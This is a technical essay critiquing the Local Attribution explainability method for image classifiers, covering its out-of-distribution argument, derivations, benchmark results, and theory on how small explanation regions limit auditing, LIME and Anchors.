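Integrated gradients computes the same kind of sum along a straight line. In Local Attribution, the path is crooked and the attack finds the endpoint, so the user doesn't have to pick a baseline.

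Three methods of this kind matter for what follows. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) directs its attacks towards particular other classes, along what *FRInGe* (2026) describes as steepest-ascent directions. MFABA (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution) uses the basic attack above with a more accurate, second-order approximation of each step. AttEXplore averages each gradient over copies of the image with randomly disturbed spatial frequencies, which makes the attack more likely to work on other models.

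An attack is worth following because it ends where the decision changes. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that the features that cause this change play a crucial role in the model's decision. The LA paper's four authors also co-wrote that paper, so it is surprising that the LA paper treats a changed decision as the point where explanation stops working.

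### The argument in four premises

Zhu and colleagues present their case partly as research questions. As premises, it runs:

1. A model answers only for in-distribution inputs. The space of possible inputs is far too large for anyone to make the model behave sensibly everywhere.
2. Long paths to a baseline, and repeated adversarial steps, leave the distribution.
3. Gradients outside the distribution carry no useful information about which features matter.
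4. Once the important features are gone, nobody can rank the rest. If one erases the cat from a photograph, it is hard to say which part of the remaining background matters more for the answer "cat".

Nobody knows which features are important until the explanation is finished. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the explainer must not change any feature much while it runs, so all its queries must stay in a small "local space" around the input.

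Zhu and colleagues illustrate their argument with an input of four features, $x = [6, 8, 6, 10]$, and a baseline of zeros. Halfway along the straight path between them, integrated gradients takes the gradient at $[3, 4, 3, 5]$. They say the model will practically never receive this input and cannot maintain its decision there, so the gradient is useless.

### Rare inputs and changed decisions

Whether the midpoint $[3, 4, 3, 5]$ is rare depends on the data, and the example omits what the four numbers represent, what data the model learned from, and what the model computes. If the numbers are pixel values, the midpoint is the same picture at half the brightness, which a camera might well produce. If they are a count of bedrooms and other facts about a house, the halved values might describe an ordinary smaller house.

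Unrealistic intermediate inputs are clearly a problem for some data. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) shows this for genetic records, where a straight line passes through combinations that have no empirical support. Rounding each value to a valid genotype doesn't help, because the combination still matches nobody. This is a reason to avoid a particular path, but only sometimes a reason to stay near the input. The paper's solution is to route the path through the records of real people in the training set, so the path can be long without leaving the data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a similar method, Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which links neighbouring data points and takes the shortest route through them to the baseline.

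A bigger problem is that Zhu and colleagues define an intermediate input as out-of-distribution if "it cannot maintain the same model decision as the original state", regardless of how probable the input is. If the original input is a refused loan applicant, every accepted customer is out-of-distribution by this rule, even though the bank has many of them on file. An impossible record, such as one with a negative number of missed payments, is in-distribution as long as the model refuses it too.

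Zhu and colleagues take the idea from work on stable explanations, in which a set of features is sufficient if adding more features leaves the decision unchanged. This is a reasonable test of whether the set is large enough, but it doesn't show that the model was never responsible for an input with a different decision.

The argument uses "out-of-distribution" in two senses. The claim that a model isn't responsible for out-of-distribution inputs depends on those inputs being improbable, while the claim that attacks leave the distribution depends on the model's decision changing. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that the attack paths reach improbable inputs. The paths do change the decision, but the model may still be perfectly reliable after the change, since a network trained on cats and dogs is responsible for classifying both.

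The decision-based definition also rules out the region around the decision boundary, which several other methods explore. LocalSurrogate centres its queries on the boundary, and the attack methods cross it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance* describes Integrated Decision Gradients, which gives the most weight to the part of the path where the output changes fastest. For a confident prediction, that part is likely to be near the boundary.

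### Gradients far from the input

Gradients can be informative even where the model's decision differs from its decision at the input. An example is the saturated model $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at the input $x = 1$. Suppose the decision is "yes" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, which happens above $x = 0.139$. Between the baseline at 0 and that point, the decision is "no", but the output rises from 0 to 0.5, about half of its total rise to 0.993. An explainer that discards the gradients there leaves that half unexplained. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) notes that integrated gradients is meant to capture such changes.

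In real networks, gradients far from any photograph could still be mostly noise. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) provides evidence on this by comparing 15 attribution methods on three image collections and two classifiers. One of the paper's own methods draws straight lines from images of random noise to the photograph. Along much of each line, the images are mostly noise and look nothing like the training data. If gradients there were useless, the method should do badly.

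It did very well. The table gives averages over all six combinations of image collection and classifier. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input, with sign | 0.254 | 0.244 |
| Gradient at the input, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Path from a generative flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 |
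| Straight path from one noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Straight paths from 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The flow model is a neural network that turns noise into realistic images, and finding its path to the photograph takes much more computation. Kavak and Wachinger also replaced its path with a straight one between the same endpoints. In 48 comparisons across different measures, the straight path did better in 10, the learned path did better in 13, and there was no detectable difference in 25. With a second generative model, whose paths are more strongly curved, the straight path did better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3.

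This is strong evidence against the general claim that distant gradients are worthless, but it doesn't show that long paths beat all local methods. Kavak and Wachinger did not include LA or SmoothGrad, and the 16-image version evaluates 1,600 gradients where the plain gradient needs one. The comparison between a black image and a single noise image is fair, though, because both use a straight path with the same number of steps. Both paths move far from the photographs, yet their deletion scores differ by a factor of two, so the choice of baseline evidently matters even when every candidate is unrealistic.

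Language models provide some evidence on the other side. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each word or word fragment in a prompt using derivatives taken at the actual prompt, without any path. On tests that remove parts of the prompt, two versions of the method significantly outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. But this may be because those versions explain the model's whole distribution over next words, or its confidence, while older methods explain the score of a single word.

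*Local Path Integration for Attribution* gives a more precise reason to stay near the input. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the model is exactly linear in each. The paper recommends choosing a baseline from the input's local distribution so that both lie in the same region. If the whole path lies in that region, the gradient is constant along it, so the path cannot distort the attribution, which is $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the gradient at $x$. The drawback is that a feature whose effect lies in another region gets no credit, as in the saturated example.

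### Ranking what is left

The claim about missing features depends on how the features interact. It is right for the product model $f = x_1 x_2$, because when $x_1$ is 0, the output is 0 whatever $x_2$ is, and the gradient for $x_2$ is also 0. Similarly, a cat's ear may count for little when the rest of the cat is gone. But in an additive model such as $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, removing the first feature does not change how much the second contributes.

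When features are redundant, the claim is backwards. Suppose either missed payments or a recent bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, and an applicant has both. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the model could be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2.$$

At $(1, 1)$ the derivative for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2 = 0$, and the derivative for $x_2$ is also 0, so an explainer that explores only near the applicant's input assigns no importance to either problem. Removing the missed payments raises the derivative for the bankruptcy to 1, so in this model the explainer can measure the effect of one key feature only after removing the other.

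Shapley values handle both cases by averaging over situations where the other features are present and where they are absent. Zhu and colleagues don't consider this option. They are right that no one can protect the important features without knowing which they are, but keeping every feature nearly fixed is only one way to deal with that problem.

### How Local Attribution works

LA confines its queries to a box around the input:

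$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\tilde x : |\tilde x_i - x_i| \le \epsilon_i\}, \qquad \epsilon_i = \frac{x_i}{s}.$$

Zhu and colleagues call the parameter $s$ the spatial range. A larger $s$ means a smaller box. In their main experiments $s$ is 20, so each feature can move by up to 5 percent of its value. For $x = [6, 8, 6, 10]$, the half-widths are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The midpoint that integrated gradients uses, $[3, 4, 3, 5]$, is ten half-widths from $x$ in every feature. Zhu and colleagues make the width proportional to the feature's value because they expect the model to be less sensitive to a given change in a large value.

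They want the attribution to measure how much the loss changes inside the box. The obvious approach is to draw random points $\tilde x$ and average the change, but to a first approximation that average is zero. The loss changes by

$$L(\tilde x; y) - L(x; y) \approx \sum_i (\tilde x_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(x; y)}{\partial x_i},$$

and for every point in the box there is a mirror image on the other side of $x$ that changes the loss by the opposite amount. The curvature of the loss would survive the averaging, but computing it in full requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, that is about 23 billion entries.

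LA avoids the cancellation by adding a deliberate step. It draws $\tilde x$ from a box of half the size and then moves it in a chosen direction to a second point, $\hat x$. The untargeted step raises the loss for the original class:

$$\hat x_i = \tilde x_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{2}\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(\tilde x; y)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right).$$

Each of the two moves covers at most half of $\epsilon_i$, so $\hat x$ stays within the full box. The total change in loss is now approximately

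$$L(\hat x; y) - L(x; y) \approx \sum_i (\tilde x_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(x; y)}{\partial x_i} + \sum_i (\hat x_i - \tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(\tilde x; y)}{\partial \tilde x_i}.$$

The first sum still averages to zero. The attribution of feature $i$ is the average of its term in the second sum.

The targeted step instead lowers the loss for a rival class $c$, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, which moves the picture towards that class. LA takes the rival classes in order of the model's confidence in them.

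Zhu and colleagues justify the targeted step using the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's raw score $z$, from which the model computes its probabilities $p$. For $L(x; y)$, this derivative is $p_y - 1$ for the original class and $p_j$ for any other class $j$. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 99 percent, the derivative is −0.01 for "cat", and the derivatives for all other classes add up to 0.01, so the untargeted gradient carries very little information about any particular alternative. If "dog" has a probability of 0.1 percent, the loss for "dog" has a derivative of −0.999 for "dog" and 0.99 for "cat", so its gradient mainly reflects how the input affects those two scores.

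### What one step measures

In an untargeted step, feature $i$ moves by $x_i/(2s)$ in the direction of its own derivative's sign. Multiplying that movement by the derivative gives

$$\frac{x_i}{2s}\left|\frac{\partial L(\tilde x; y)}{\partial \tilde x_i}\right|.$$

If the derivatives at $[6, 8, 6, 10]$ are 2, −1, 0 and 0.4, the scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0 and 0.10. Each score is the absolute value of Gradient × Input, applied to the loss, times a constant that does not affect the ranking. LA averages this quantity over a few nearby points.

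Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. Both features get positive scores, even though the first has a positive derivative and the second a negative one, so increasing the first makes the model less sure of the class and increasing the second makes it more sure.

A feature whose value is zero cannot move, so it always scores zero. This would be serious for the loan applicant, since having no years of credit history may be why the bank refused. In images, the problem affects black pixels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and mid-grey pixels if they run from −1 to 1. With the second encoding, the formula as written also gives every pixel darker than mid-grey a negative width, which makes no sense. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels a score of zero, a defect that Kavak and Wachinger call baseline blindness and illustrate with a dark ski mask.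 But a user of integrated gradients can choose another baseline, whereas LA's blind spot is always at zero.

This matters for the proof that LA satisfies Sensitivity, a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution methods. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Zhu and colleagues reason that the scores sum to the expected change in loss, so when the loss changes, the scores can't all be zero. That guarantees a non-zero score for some feature, but not necessarily for the one that differs. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their own extension of AttEXplore in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*. They note that this kind of sum does not establish Sensitivity because their method has no baseline that differs from the input in one feature.

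The targeted steps are harder to interpret because the printed formulas disagree. In the text, the step moves the input towards the rival class, but a plus sign in the pseudocode moves it away. The pseudocode also subtracts the targeted contributions from the total, although according to the text the effects of the two kinds of step add up. Under the pseudocode, a feature that strongly affects whether the model chooses "cat" or "dog" would have its attribution score reduced for that effect. When the model is confident, the targeted gradients are much larger than the untargeted ones, so the subtraction could almost reverse the ranking of features. LA's high insertion scores make it unlikely that the software does this.

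### The points it actually visits

The derivation assumes that the points $\tilde x$ are spread symmetrically around the input. In practice LA doesn't draw them at random. It computes each from the gradient at the previous one:

$$x^{k} = x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{k-1}; y)\big), \qquad x^0 = x.$$

Unlike the attack methods, LA restarts from $x$ every time, so repeated steps don't carry it further away. Zhu and colleagues argue that this saves effort because LA doesn't need to try the other direction when a feature's gradient keeps its sign. If the sign flips, they consider the feature sensitive, and LA explores it in both directions.

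But the points are no longer symmetric. After the start, each one is a corner of the half-size box, and LA picks the corner that the last gradient says will raise the loss. For the first corner, the sum that was supposed to average to zero is

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i}{2s}\left|\frac{\partial L(x; y)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which is the largest value it can take anywhere in the half-size box. It also equals the total of the scores from LA's first step. In the four-feature example, both are 0.60.

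When the loss is exactly linear inside the box, for instance, the gradient's signs never change, so every step after the first lands on the same corner, and 20 iterations visit only two distinct points. In the example, moving from $x$ to that corner and then taking the deliberate step raises the loss by 1.20, but the attributions account for only 0.60. The scores can still rank the features sensibly because they average gradients near the input, but they don't divide up the expected change in loss, as the theorem claims they do.

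The asymmetry also means that LA may violate its own requirement that queries keep the model's original decision. The box limits how far the queries go, but the steps inside it are chosen to change that decision as quickly as possible. Zhu and colleagues report that two or more adversarial steps are enough to lose the original decision in other methods, but they don't report how many of LA's own queries keep it. A small step also doesn't guarantee a realistic image.

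Twenty or 30 random points can be enough to estimate the average gradient over a box with some 150,000 dimensions, just as a random poll of a thousand people can be accurate for a country of any size. The points don't have to cover the box, which would be impossible because the half-size box has $2^{150{,}528}$ corners, a number with more than 45,000 digits. If the gradient hardly varies within the box, a single point is enough.

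LA's sample isn't random, so this defence doesn't apply. Each point depends on the one before, all of them lie on the side where the loss seems to rise, and only the input itself is in the box's interior. A corner is also about 1.7 times as far from $x$ as a typical random point in the box. LA gives a fair picture of the loss near its steepest directions, but that falls well short of supporting Zhu and colleagues' claim that the intermediate points thoroughly encompass the local space.

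### The 2024 experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested LA on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared LA with eleven other methods for explaining the predictions of four image classifiers, using 30 iterations for MaxViT-T and 20 for the other three classifiers. The table gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score for LA and six of the other methods.

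| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA | 0.544 / 0.074 | 0.520 / 0.049 | 0.421 / 0.043 | 0.671 / 0.233 |
| AttEXplore | 0.443 / 0.081 | 0.324 / 0.055 | 0.299 / 0.044 | 0.407 / 0.251 |
| AGI | 0.404 / 0.087 | 0.415 / 0.062 | 0.329 / 0.054 | 0.521 / 0.245 |
| MFABA | 0.323 / 0.099 | 0.146 / 0.083 | 0.114 / 0.061 | 0.281 / 0.429 |
| Gradient | 0.312 / 0.102 | 0.134 / 0.085 | 0.097 / 0.064 | 0.303 / 0.244 |
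| SmoothGrad | 0.187 / 0.037 | 0.124 / 0.023 | 0.127 / 0.017 | 0.464 / 0.163 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.109 / 0.045 | 0.058 / 0.028 | 0.045 / 0.022 | 0.324 / 0.263 |

LA has the highest insertion score on all four networks, between 23 and 29 percent above the next best method. It led again on a second set of 1,000 ImageNet images for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. (For MaxViT-T, the paper's table of those results repeats the VGG16 figures to the last digit, presumably by mistake.)

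On deletion, SmoothGrad and Guided Integrated Gradients, which bends the path to avoid noisy gradients, beat LA on all four networks. Ordinary integrated gradients, the main method the argument criticizes, beats it on three. Zhu and colleagues reply that deletion matters less, because removing the important features first makes the ranking of the others meaningless. That reply relies on the fourth premise, which is one of the claims the experiment was meant to support.

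This pattern is odd for a local method. Unlike the deletion test, the insertion test begins far from the input, at a blank or nearly blank image where the model can't maintain its decision. By Zhu and colleagues' own standard, the first part of the insertion test is out-of-distribution, yet this is the test on which LA excels.

LA's lead also depends on how one ranks the pixels. Earlier studies ranked the three colour channels separately. Zhu and colleagues consider this a bias and rank all the values together, but they report the older scores too. With the older scores, LA's lead over AttEXplore on Inception-v3 shrinks from 23 percent to 4 percent (0.646 against 0.619), and AttEXplore is slightly ahead on VGG16. AttEXplore also has the better deletion score on all four networks.

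The results make it hard to tell whether LA does well because it stays close to the input. AGI, which crosses the decision boundary, ranks first or second on insertion among the other methods for every network. The plain gradient, which never leaves the input, is far behind LA. A direct test would run LA with and without the restart from $x$ and change nothing else, but the paper doesn't include one.

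The closest thing to it is an experiment on the spatial range. On Inception-v3, the insertion score peaked at $s = 10$, where the box is twice as wide as at the $s = 20$ used in the main experiments. The deletion score got worse as the box shrank, so it was also better at $s = 10$ than at $s = 20$.

Even this result is ambiguous, because the paper uses $s$ for two things. It sets the width of the box, and in the pseudocode it is also the number of rival classes for the targeted steps. If the software follows the pseudocode, raising $s$ from 10 to 20 halves the box's width and doubles the number of rivals, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the score. The pseudocode also implies $s+1$ queries per iteration, or 420 per image at $s = 20$ with 20 iterations.

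The other ablations, in which Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, are also less favourable to the theory than they look:

- **Width of the box.** Widths proportional to the pixel's value worked better than a constant width on every network. But in an untargeted step, a proportional width also multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which moves bright pixels up the ranking. If the insertion test starts from a black image, adding bright pixels first changes the picture fastest, so the benefit may have nothing to do with the shape of the neighbourhood.
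- **Type of step.** Untargeted steps alone had higher insertion scores than targeted steps alone, with similar deletion scores. The mathematical argument for targeted steps would have suggested the opposite for confident predictions.
- **Number of iterations.** More iterations raised the insertion score, with diminishing returns, but they also made the deletion score worse.

### Later comparisons

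*ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include three of the four who wrote the LA paper, describes a software package containing LA and many competing methods. For the four original networks, its LA scores match the older-style scores of 2024 to three decimals, so they add little independent confirmation. But the comparison also includes a fifth network and some stronger methods. Iterative Search Attribution, from the same group, has a higher insertion score than LA on all five networks, for example 0.723 against 0.646 on Inception-v3. Grad-CAM, an older method that produces coarse heat maps from a network's internal layers, beats LA on three.

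LA is also slow. According to *ABE*, it takes 25 to 100 seconds to explain one image, while integrated gradients takes about 0.08 to 0.5 seconds. LA's deletion score is worse than that of integrated gradients on all five networks.

LA does much worse on text. *ABE* tests it on film and business reviews with two classifiers. On film reviews with one of them, integrated gradients scores 0.907 for insertion and 0.095 for deletion, while LA scores 0.841 and 0.823. Such a high deletion score means that the model's confidence in its answer stays high long after the words LA ranks highest are removed. Across the four combinations of classifier and data, LA has a lower insertion score than integrated gradients in three and a far worse deletion score in all four. Part of the reason may be the box, since a text classifier represents words by lists of numbers that can be positive or negative, and 5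 percent of such a number has no obvious meaning.

*ABE* acknowledges that LA may miss interactions between features that only appear over a wider range. It also drops the decision-based objection to distant queries without saying so, stating instead that when a perturbation changes the model's output, the change highlights features that are pivotal to the decision boundary. Its general procedure for attribution allows any sequence of small steps, wherever the sequence ends.

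Yavari and colleagues, from a different group, compared AGI and AttEXplore with integrated gradients on five networks but did not include LA. AttEXplore averaged 0.403 on insertion and 0.141 on deletion, against 0.222 and 0.185 for integrated gradients. AGI was also better than integrated gradients on both averages, though not on every network. At least by these measures, crossing the decision boundary evidently doesn't ruin an attribution.

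Results from another method give a reason for caution about LA's main success, its insertion score. That method adjusts AttEXplore's perturbations for each image, choosing the setting that scores best on a shortened insertion test. On Inception-v3, this raised the full insertion score from 0.532 to 0.554 but lowered the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay within the labelled object from 89.4 to 87.1 percent. The labelled object isn't a perfect reference either, because a classifier may legitimately use the background. The LA paper supports its method with the two perturbation scores and a selection of heat maps, but includes no such check on location.

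## What is lost when the region is too small

A linear surrogate usually fits a model better in a small region than in a large one, so shrinking the region is an easy way to make an explanation accurate. Useful explanations cover more than a single point, where a perfect fit is uninformative, but less than the whole input space, where a surrogate that fits could replace the model. Several results show what an explanation loses as its region shrinks.

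The gradient is close to that limit, because it describes only vanishingly small changes. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what such an explanation implies about the model's predictions elsewhere. They imagine a user who knows the model's output at $x$ and the class of functions the model comes from, such as decision trees of any depth. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some combinations of predictions the model might make on a random sample of inputs.

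By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A differentiable function with any given slope at $x$ can bend sharply right next to $x$ and take any values at any finite set of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's gradient and curvature are small. For example, suppose a model with one feature has a slope of 2 at $x$ and a second derivative that never exceeds 1 in size. If the feature increases by 0.5, the output must rise by 1, give or take 0.125.

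### Checking explanations against real decisions

A small region also makes an explanation hard to check. Suppose applicants who distrust a bank pool their decisions and explanations to see whether the explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the local loss of an explanation $(R_x, g_x)$ as the share of real cases in the region $R_x$ that the simple classifier $g_x$ gets wrong:

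$$L(x) = \Pr_{z \sim P}\,[\,g_x(z) \neq f(z) \mid z \in R_x\,].$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$, such as 10 percent, and tries to estimate how many inputs have explanations with a local loss of at least $\gamma$. The auditor sees only a random sample of $n$ inputs with their decisions and explanations, and can't run the model on other inputs.

To estimate one explanation's loss directly, the auditor needs other sampled inputs in its region. On average there are $n$ times the local mass of them, so a region with a local mass of one in a million is probably empty unless the sample is enormous. An auditor might still hope to combine many poor estimates into a good one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, and $\epsilon$ the larger of the two error tolerances in their definition of an accurate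 estimate. For every auditor, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 when

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grow roughly as $1/\lambda$.

They also describe an auditor that succeeds with $1/(\lambda \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2) + 1/\epsilon_2^2$ inputs, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the two tolerances. It splits the sample in half and checks the explanations from one half against the decisions in the other. Both bounds imply that halving the local mass roughly doubles the data needed. The constants in the lower bound are small, though. With tolerances of 0.01 and a local mass of one in a billion, the proof guarantees failure only for sample sizes at least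 a hundred times smaller than $1/\lambda$.

### Three concentric spheres

These bounds matter because good explanations can't always have a large local mass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii, each with a third of the probability. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. An explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier inside it. They prove that at any point on the outer sphere, such an explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features.

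In a large ball, parts of the middle sphere lie between parts of the other two, so a flat boundary can't separate them. A small enough ball avoids this problem but contains only a small cap of the spheres, and the cap's share of the surface shrinks exponentially as features are added. With $d = 10$, the local mass is at most 1 in 19,683, so a bank with a million customers would expect at most about 51 of them in the region. With $d = 20$, it is at most about 1 in 1.16 billion, and the same bank would almost certainly have no other customer there.

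The example depends on the shape of the explanation as well as its size. The rule "every input farther from the centre than the midpoint between the outer two spheres is in the first class" is perfectly accurate on these data and has a local mass of 1/3. The theorem covers only balls with linear classifiers, so it doesn't apply to this rule. A different kind of region can remove the conflict between accuracy and local mass, provided someone knows which kind to look for.

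The auditing result has other limits. An auditor who can query the model can generate as many test inputs in a region as needed, although these inputs may not resemble real cases. The framework doesn't cover Shapley values. An explanation that passes the audit may still be untrustworthy, because an accurate surrogate can mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in complex, high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

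Even an auditor with the model's code may need data from the regions, unless the explanation allows no exceptions. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of estimating the average decision in the neighbourhood of each input, which covers auditing explanations whose classifier is constant. Many small, separate neighbourhoods can make the required sample very large or even infinite. This can happen even when the learner knows the model exactly, because the average also depends on how often each input occurs.

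### Explanations learned from a limited sample

Some explainers have the same shortage of data as the auditor. MAPLE, for example, fits its surrogates to a fixed set of real records, weighting those near the explained input more heavily. A small neighbourhood contains few of these records, so the surrogate may fit them well but other records badly.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, analysed this problem with a measure they call mirrored neighbourhood fidelity:

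$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim N_z}\big[(f(z) - g_x(z))^2\big].$$

To compute mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), one takes a real input $z$, picks a point $x$ from a neighbourhood $N_z$ around it, and uses the explanation for $x$ to predict the model's output at $z$. Despite its name, MNF is an error, so lower is better. The more common measure draws $x$ from the data and tests its explanation on artificial points nearby, whereas MNF always tests explanations on real inputs.

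How well the explanations carry over to new records depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. For $m$ training records, with $p_i$ the density of the neighbourhood around record $i$, Li and colleagues define the disjointedness factor as

$$\rho = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x)^2}\; dx.$$

$\rho$ is 1 if all neighbourhoods are the same and $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap. With high probability, the MNF on new data is provably at most the MNF on the training records plus a term proportional to $\rho\,\mathcal{R}\ln m$. $\mathcal{R}$ measures the flexibility of the surrogates and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

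In a simple case where each neighbourhood contains a share $q$ of the data, $\rho$ equals $1/\sqrt{q}$. Leaving out the logarithm, the extra term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{qm}$, where $qm$ is the average number of training records in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 records and neighbourhoods that each contain 1 percent of them, $qm$ is 100 and $1/\sqrt{qm}$ is 1/10. If each neighbourhood contains only one record, the extra term doesn't shrink as the data set grows. Widening the neighbourhoods reduces this term but makes the training records harder to fit.

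Li and colleagues tested the trade-off on several public regression data sets. They trained neural networks, fitted linear explanations to half of the held-out records, and measured the error on the other half. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the records used for fitting rose steadily, but the error on new records fell over part of the range. The narrowest neighbourhoods therefore did not give the lowest error on new records. At moderate widths, $\rho$ grew only as about $m^{0.2}$, so ten times as much data would roughly halve the extra term.

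The bound concerns the average over all inputs and doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is good. In high-dimensional data such as images, neighbourhoods of the size used in practice hardly overlap, and the bound is useless. The bound also matters less for explainers that generate their own queries. A method that draws points from a normal distribution around the input, and only has to fit the model on that distribution, can reduce the sampling error by querying the model at more points.

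### LIME with a narrow kernel

LIME generates its own queries, but it can still run short of useful ones because it samples widely and then discounts the distant samples. The default weights for tables hardly discount anything. For images, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the weights discount samples too heavily. They describe LIME as keeping or removing each patch with equal probability and giving an image with $k$ missing patches the weight $\exp(-k/\sigma^2)$. With the default width of $\sigma = 0.25$ and 20 patches, a typical query has 10 missing patches and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a query with one missing patch has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and only about one query in 50,000 has at most one patch missing.

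LIME also penalises large coefficients. When nearly all the sample weights are close to zero, the penalty outweighs the errors and pushes every coefficient towards zero. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the model's output at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. They also ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches from each run. At the default width, only about 40 percent of the patches in either of two runs' top 20 appeared in both, even with more than 2,000 queries.

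These weights assume that distance grows with the number of missing patches. With a bounded measure such as cosine distance, a picture with half its patches missing would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same kernel width. A kernel width is therefore hard to interpret unless the distance measure is also known.

Tan and colleagues propose sampling from the narrow distribution directly. In one version, GLIME-Binomial, each patch stays with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and all queries count equally. With unlimited queries this gives the same explanation as LIME, but they report stable results after 200 to 400 queries even at the default width. At that width, each patch stays with probability of about 0.9999999, so 400 queries of a 20-patch photograph would almost certainly all be the original photograph. The explanation would be stable but contain nothing beyond the prediction, as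 with a region of one point. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the probability is 0.98, so about one query in three lacks at least one patch, and the method can learn from how the model responds to those changes.

A narrow kernel can still produce meaningful coefficients. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), without a penalty, LIME's coefficients approach those of Occlusion, which removes one patch at a time, as the kernel width shrinks to zero. The collapse comes from combining tiny weights with a penalty and a limited number of queries.

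Other evidence on the kernel width is mixed. In experiments in *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the kernel made the explanations more stable but worsened the surrogate's fit. In a simulation with a known structure in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), LIME recovered that structure more clearly with narrower kernels. When the structure is unknown, according to the same paper, there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width. According to *BayLIME* (2020), changing the width can easily reverse an explanation.

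A narrow neighbourhood can also require more queries, depending on the fitting algorithm. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fit surrogates with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients that exactly match the model at $x$. They draw queries from a distribution that concentrates around $x$ as a parameter $s$ increases. They want the model's output to stay close to $f(x)$ on all queries where the surrogate has the same value as at $x$. The error by this standard is at most $(1 + e^{-s})^k$ times the surrogate's ordinary squared error. With five coefficients, the factor falls from 32 at $s = 0$, where the queries are uniform, to about 1.9 at $s = 2$. The number of queries needed for the guarantee grows as $e^{2s}$ for their fast algorithm but doesn't depend on $s$ for a slower, exact one.

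### Anchors

Instead of fixing the size of the region in advance, an explainer can let it grow for as long as the explanation holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do this with rules such as "three or more missed payments". Precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule $R$ gets the same prediction as $x$. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest local mass among those that are precise enough:

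$$\max_{R \ni x}\; \Pr_{z \sim P}[z \in R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{z \sim P}[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \in R] \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 95 percent. Because it estimates precision from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Suppose a model refuses everyone with at least three missed payments, and an applicant has twelve. The rules "ten or more" and "three or more" are both perfectly precise, but the second is the better anchor because it applies to more borrowers. A gradient at twelve missed payments would be zero. From the anchor, the applicant can learn that having nine fewer missed payments still wouldn't be enough, but not whether someone with two would be accepted, because the anchor describes only cases inside its region.

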